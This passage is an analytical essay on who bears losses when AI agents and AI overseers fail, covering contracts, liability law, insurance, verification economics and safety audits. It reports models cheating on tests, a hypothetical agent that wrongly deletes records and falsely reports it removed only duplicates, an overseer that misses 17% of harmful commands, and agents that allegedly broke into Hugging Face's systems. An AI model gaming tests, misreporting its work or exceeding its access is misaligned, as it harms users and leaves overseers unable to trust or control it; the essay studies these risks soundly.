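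Warnings can reduce cheating without retraining. When Kouremetis told models which shortcuts were forbidden and that cheating would mean automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. A model can respond to a threat even if it has nothing to lose, because it has learned from human writing how people respond. That makes its response hard to predict from the size of the penalty, which Becker's formula would use.

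Many harmful actions also bring an AI agent nothing comparable to a fraudster's gain. Anthropic's overseer mainly targets agents that try too hard to help or misunderstand what a command will affect. An agent that deletes the wrong files because the request was vague resembles a careless employee more than a dishonest claimant. Clearer instructions, or an account without permission to delete shared files, may prevent such mistakes more easily than better lie detection.

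Punishment also works differently when one model does the work of thousands of people. A developer can retrain the model and change every copy that receives the update. Insurers have no such power over their customers, because fining one claimant leaves the others as they were.

One company can supply both the agent and the overseer, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. This helps because the company knows how the agent tends to behave and can fix both models when it discovers a weakness. But the company also decides how strict the check should be and publishes most of the figures on how well the check works. Anthropic has paid for the overseer's computing on most plans since August 2026, while the user is usually the first to suffer when the overseer misses a harmful command. A stricter overseer would interrupt more work and might make the product less attractive.

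A customer with a lot at stake has good reason to measure the miss rate independently, even though Anthropic has a reputation to protect and published the unflattering 17% figure itself. The customer could insert harmless imitations of dangerous commands into its own agents' sessions, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many the overseer blocks.

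## Who pays when an AI overseer misses something

Suppose a company stores treatment and billing records for dental practices. It uses an AI agent to remove duplicate entries, and an AI overseer from another vendor reviews each large deletion. The agent mistakes separate visits for duplicates and deletes three years of one practice's records. It reports that it removed only duplicates, and the overseer approves both the deletion and the report. By the time a receptionist notices, newer backups have overwritten the last one that contained the records.

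The practice spends $120,000 rebuilding its files from paper forms and bank statements. It loses another $280,000 because it can't bill for treatments it can no longer document. It pays the records company $30,000 a year. The records company pays $15,000 a year to the overseer's vendor and $60,000 to the developer of the agent's model. These figures are invented, but the contract terms that follow are common.

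### The practice and the records company

The practice bears the loss first, and its contract is with the records company. Many identity vendors' contracts cap liability at one year's fees and exclude indirect losses such as lost income. If the practice's contract has the same limits, the practice would recover at most $30,000. A client with more bargaining power might negotiate a higher limit for lost data, such as $300,000 with lost income covered.

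California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars the records company from defending itself by claiming that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so it also covers the overseer's vendor and the model developer.

AB 316 removes only that defence. The records company may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the loss, or that the practice was partly at fault for keeping no copy of its own. AB 316 also leaves the cap in the contract in place. California courts refuse to enforce such caps when one party wilfully injures another, but the agent's false report probably wouldn't count as wilful injury, because a court would look for a person who meant to do harm.

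Using outside software doesn't relieve the records company of its duty to the practice. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) distinguish where software carries out a task from where someone has to answer for the result. They argue that accountability is hard to move when checking is expensive and responsibility is difficult to transfer, so a buyer may remain accountable whichever seller's software did the work.

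Hydari and Muzaffar also describe "rule debt", which builds up when a company's rules move out of its managed systems and into informal instructions to an agent. At the records company, the definition of a duplicate might exist only in a prompt with no owner, version history or record of testing. The company would then struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate their theory with examples but do not test it on data.

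### The overseer's vendor and the model developer

The records company can try to recover its loss from the overseer's vendor, but the vendor probably has a similar cap, here $15,000. The vendor may owe nothing if it never promised to catch every error and had disclosed a miss rate, such as the 17% that Anthropic reported for Claude Code.

Recovering losses from the model developer is even harder. The 2025 standard commercial terms of both Anthropic and OpenAI generally excluded indirect losses and capped liability for other losses at 12 months' fees. Anthropic's exclusions included lost data. Both companies promised to defend customers against certain copyright claims, but not to pay for an agent's mistakes. Large customers can negotiate different terms.

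The practice could try to sue the vendor or the developer directly, but it has no contract with either, and American negligence law often bars claims between strangers for purely financial losses. OpenAI's terms also required business customers to cover third-party claims over applications they had built. If the practice won against OpenAI, the records company might therefore have to pay.

The next table shows who bears the $400,000 if the vendor pays its full cap and the developer pays nothing. In the last column, the records company has insurance with a $25,000 deductible.

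| Loss bearer | Standard cap | $300,000 cap, no insurance | $300,000 cap, insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental practice | $370,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Records company | $15,000 | $285,000 | $25,000 |
| Overseer's vendor | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Model developer | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Records company's insurer | $0 | $0 | $260,000 |

Under the standard cap, the practice bears more than 90% of a loss it could have done little to prevent beyond keeping its own backup. The companies that chose, built and ran the overseer pay $30,000 between them.

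### What European product law would change

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. A manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if it was careful, and it can't use a contract to avoid this liability.

The directive would still not help the practice. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Contracts and national law still govern business losses, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

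If the deleted files recorded a patient's penicillin allergy and a dentist then prescribed penicillin, the patient might be able to claim compensation for the injury from the manufacturer of the records software. The maker of a defective component, which could include the model or the overseer, may also be liable. A person whose AI assistant deleted their family photographs could also claim compensation, unless they could restore the photographs at no cost.

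Claimants still have to prove a defect and show that it caused the harm. Courts may presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it has to disclose, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The legal test is whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, so it is unclear whether an overseer with a known miss rate is defective each time it misses something.

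Under the directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product may also agree by contract not to recover its losses from that company. If the overseer's vendor were a start-up with such a contract, the manufacturer would bear the cost of the vendor's mistake.

### The first lawsuits

Courts have not yet decided a case like that of the deleted records. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That dispute involved one company and one customer, with no overseer or outside developer to share the blame.

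Two suits filed in San Francisco in 2026 concern the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, filed the first in September. The nonprofit argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by causing unauthorized access to Hugging Face's systems, and it relies on AB 316 to counter the defense that the agents acted on their own. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the nonprofit also alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running without proper safeguards. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

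California's attorney general filed the second suit in November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in tests, and that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only days later, from Hugging Face. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab faces.

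The state wants fines of $2,500 per violation, the surrender of gains, and a court order to stop the harm. The fines would come to only $200,000 if a court counted 80 violations, but they could be far higher if it counted every person who was misled. Fines go to public funds and don't compensate the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in either case, and neither case involves a business customer whose contract limits its damages. A ruling against OpenAI would show how courts treat harm to strangers, but the dental practice's contract would still cap its damages at $30,000.

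### Insurance for an agent's mistakes

General liability insurance, which many American businesses carry, would probably not cover the deleted records. The standard policy pays for injury and damage to tangible property and excludes lost electronic data. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, has offered insurers optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. These clauses matter more to the patient with the allergy, because an ordinary policy might otherwise have covered the injury.

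The records company would more likely turn to its professional liability policy, which covers mistakes in the services it sells. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a clause for such policies that excludes almost any use of AI. If its policy had that clause, the records company would bear $285,000 under the higher cap instead of $25,000. The practice's own cyber policy might pay to restore the files if it covers accidental deletion by a supplier as well as attacks.

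Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. Armilla first tests a customer's AI system, and the policy pays if the system later performs worse than it did in the test. This covers deterioration but not weaknesses the system already had. If the overseer missed 17% of dangerous actions when Armilla tested it and still misses 17%, the policy might not pay for the deleted records.

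The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) links insurance for AI agents to a certification called AIUC-1. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service that combines this certification with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over customers' data. The service includes quarterly technical tests of the agents. Repeating the tests is useful because a developer can update a model at any time, and last year's results may be of little use for judging the new version.

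An insurer that certifies an agent and also pays for its mistakes has a reason to test it properly, unlike the pandemic lenders, which earned fees on loans that the government guaranteed. But insurers usually rely on most customers not having an accident at the same time, and an agent can make the same mistake for many customers at once. If a faulty update caused the same deletion at 1,000 insured companies in one night, payments of $260,000 each would total $260 million.

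Developers also acknowledge the uncertainty. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The company noted that autonomous abilities could increase the harm from errors and misalignment.

### Why a firm that bears part of the harm checks too little

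The records company could have had an employee review every large deletion after the overseer passed it. Suppose it makes 2,000 such deletions a year, one in 1,000 would destroy valuable records, and the overseer misses 17% of those. On average, 0.34 harmful deletions a year get through, causing $136,000 of damage at $400,000 each. Reviewing every deletion at $20 apiece would cost $40,000. If the reviewer caught half of what the overseer missed, this would prevent $68,000 of damage, so the review is worth running for everyone taken together. Whether it is worth running for the records company depends on the contracts:

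| | Cost to the company per missed deletion | Company's yearly saving from a $40,000 review |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cap | $15,000 | $2,550 |
| $300,000 cap, no insurance | $285,000 | $48,450 |
| $300,000 cap, insured | $25,000 | $4,250 |

Only the uninsured company with the higher cap would save money by paying for the review. If the company is insured, the review would save the insurer $44,200, so the insurer would have a reason to require it or charge less to companies that do it.

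Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe this problem for the whole economy. In their model, a firm chooses how much to spend on verification, B, so as to minimise

**C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))L**

C(B) is the cost of checking. L is the amount of work the firm gives to AI agents, s(B) is the share of that work the firm can reliably verify, and τ measures how well the agents' behaviour matches what people want, from 0 to 1. Together, L, s(B) and τ give the amount of unverified, misaligned work. The "priced liability", ℓ, is what the firm pays for each unit of that work, whether through lawsuits, insurance premiums or damage to its reputation.

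The firm increases its checking until a little more would cost as much as the liability it avoids. It therefore checks more when ℓ is higher or when it uses more agents, and less when the agents are better aligned. If ℓ is zero, checking avoids no liability, so the firm spends the minimum on it.

Catalini and colleagues add a second reason why firms check too little. When one firm investigates its agents, it produces tools and knowledge that help others. If the records company discovered why its agent confused separate visits with duplicates, the overseer's vendor could fix the fault for every customer. The records company would pay for the whole investigation but receive only a small part of the benefit. Customers also find it hard to tell carefully checked services from unchecked ones, so the unchecked ones, which are cheaper, can drive out the better ones.

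### False confidence from AI checkers

Replacing human checkers with an AI overseer makes checking cheaper, so a firm can count more of its work as verified. Catalini and colleagues argue that this can create false confidence, because the overseer may miss the same errors as the agent it checks. The recorded share of verified work then rises while the agents' behaviour gets worse.

In their model, alignment settles at

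**τ = T/(T + ηG)**

where T is the human effort spent on steering and checking, G is the gap between what agents can do and what people can verify, and η is how quickly that gap pulls agents away from people's intentions. With T = 0.2, G = 0.2 and η = 1, alignment settles at 50%. Suppose AI checkers halve the measured gap to 0.1, but their shared errors multiply η by four. Alignment then falls to 33%. If shared errors multiply η by only 1.5, it rises to 57%.

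AI checking therefore does harm in this example only if the multiplier exceeds two. Catalini and colleagues assume that it is much larger than one, but they do not estimate it or any of the model's other quantities, and they only sketch some of the extensions. Their model shows how false confidence could arise without establishing that it does. The evidence that models make similar mistakes supports their concern. But Anthropic's overseer caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, so an AI checker can be an improvement where people mostly click "approve".

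### The case against strict liability

Catalini and colleagues favour measures that raise ℓ, including strict liability and compulsory insurance. Under strict liability without a cap, the records company would owe the practice the full $400,000 however careful the company had been. It would then pay for the $40,000 review, but would also bear the average of $68,000 a year in damage that the review doesn't prevent.

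That could stop a company from using a worthwhile agent. Suppose the agent saves the records company $100,000 a year in wages and gives its clients faster service worth $80,000. The total benefit of $180,000 is well above the $108,000 cost of reviews and remaining damage, but the company would lose $8,000 a year unless it could charge clients for some of their benefit. It probably could raise its fees, so the objection is weaker here than for services that benefit people who never pay for them.

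Strict liability also fails when the company can't pay. If the agent made the same mistake at 50 practices, the damage would be $20 million. A start-up with $500,000 in assets could pay at most 2.5% of that, so a $20 million judgment would deter its owners little more than a $500,000 one. Compulsory insurance would help pay the victims, but it would improve checking only if the insurer inspected the company or adjusted its premium. It might also shut out small firms that no insurer wanted to cover. Catalini and colleagues expect that a few large underwriters could come to dominate careful verification.

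A practice that expected full compensation would also have less reason to keep its own backup, which might cost a few hundred dollars a year and prevent most of the loss. Courts could reduce the award if the practice kept no backup, but they would then have to judge how careful the practice had been as well as the size of the damage.

Negligence law might achieve much of the same result at a lower cost to the company. Under Hand's test, skipping a $40,000 review that prevents $68,000 of damage is negligent. If the company ran the review, it would owe nothing for the remaining accidents, and clients would bear those losses. But a court needs to know how often the overseer fails, and the client has no access to those records. Strict liability avoids this problem, so it is more attractive where only the vendor or developer can measure the miss rate.

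### The audits promised to the White House

Outside audits could supply some of that missing information. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their AI systems work as intended. They also promised internal controls to keep their models from breaking into other systems, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the announcement included no means of enforcing it.

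Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to each hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety monitoring team by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then, but there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

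Each company hires its own auditor, so it will presumably pay the fee. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could agree to examine only a few controls, including some it had helped to design, and then issue a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and might gain from stricter qualifications, but the conflict she describes is familiar. The firms that ran China's pollution monitors didn't depend on cities for their monitoring work, yet pollution readings still fell after cities gave them other work.

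*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a possible remedy, tested on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, although far fewer people are qualified to audit an advanced AI model than to measure factory pollution.

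The published commitments don't make auditors liable for what they miss. An auditor's duty to the developer will depend on their contract, which may include another liability cap. Outsiders would have a weaker claim. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that an accounting firm generally owes a duty of care in an audit only to its client, with exceptions for fraud and for people the auditor specifically intended to rely on the audit. A dental practice that chose its records company because the underlying model had passed an audit would probably recover nothing from the auditor.

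The audit might not have covered the cause of the loss, because it concerns the developer's models and controls. The records company wrote the instructions about duplicates, gave the agent permission to delete files and decided how long to keep backups. An insurer could examine those choices before offering cover, and could use the developer's audit to judge the model if it had access to the results.
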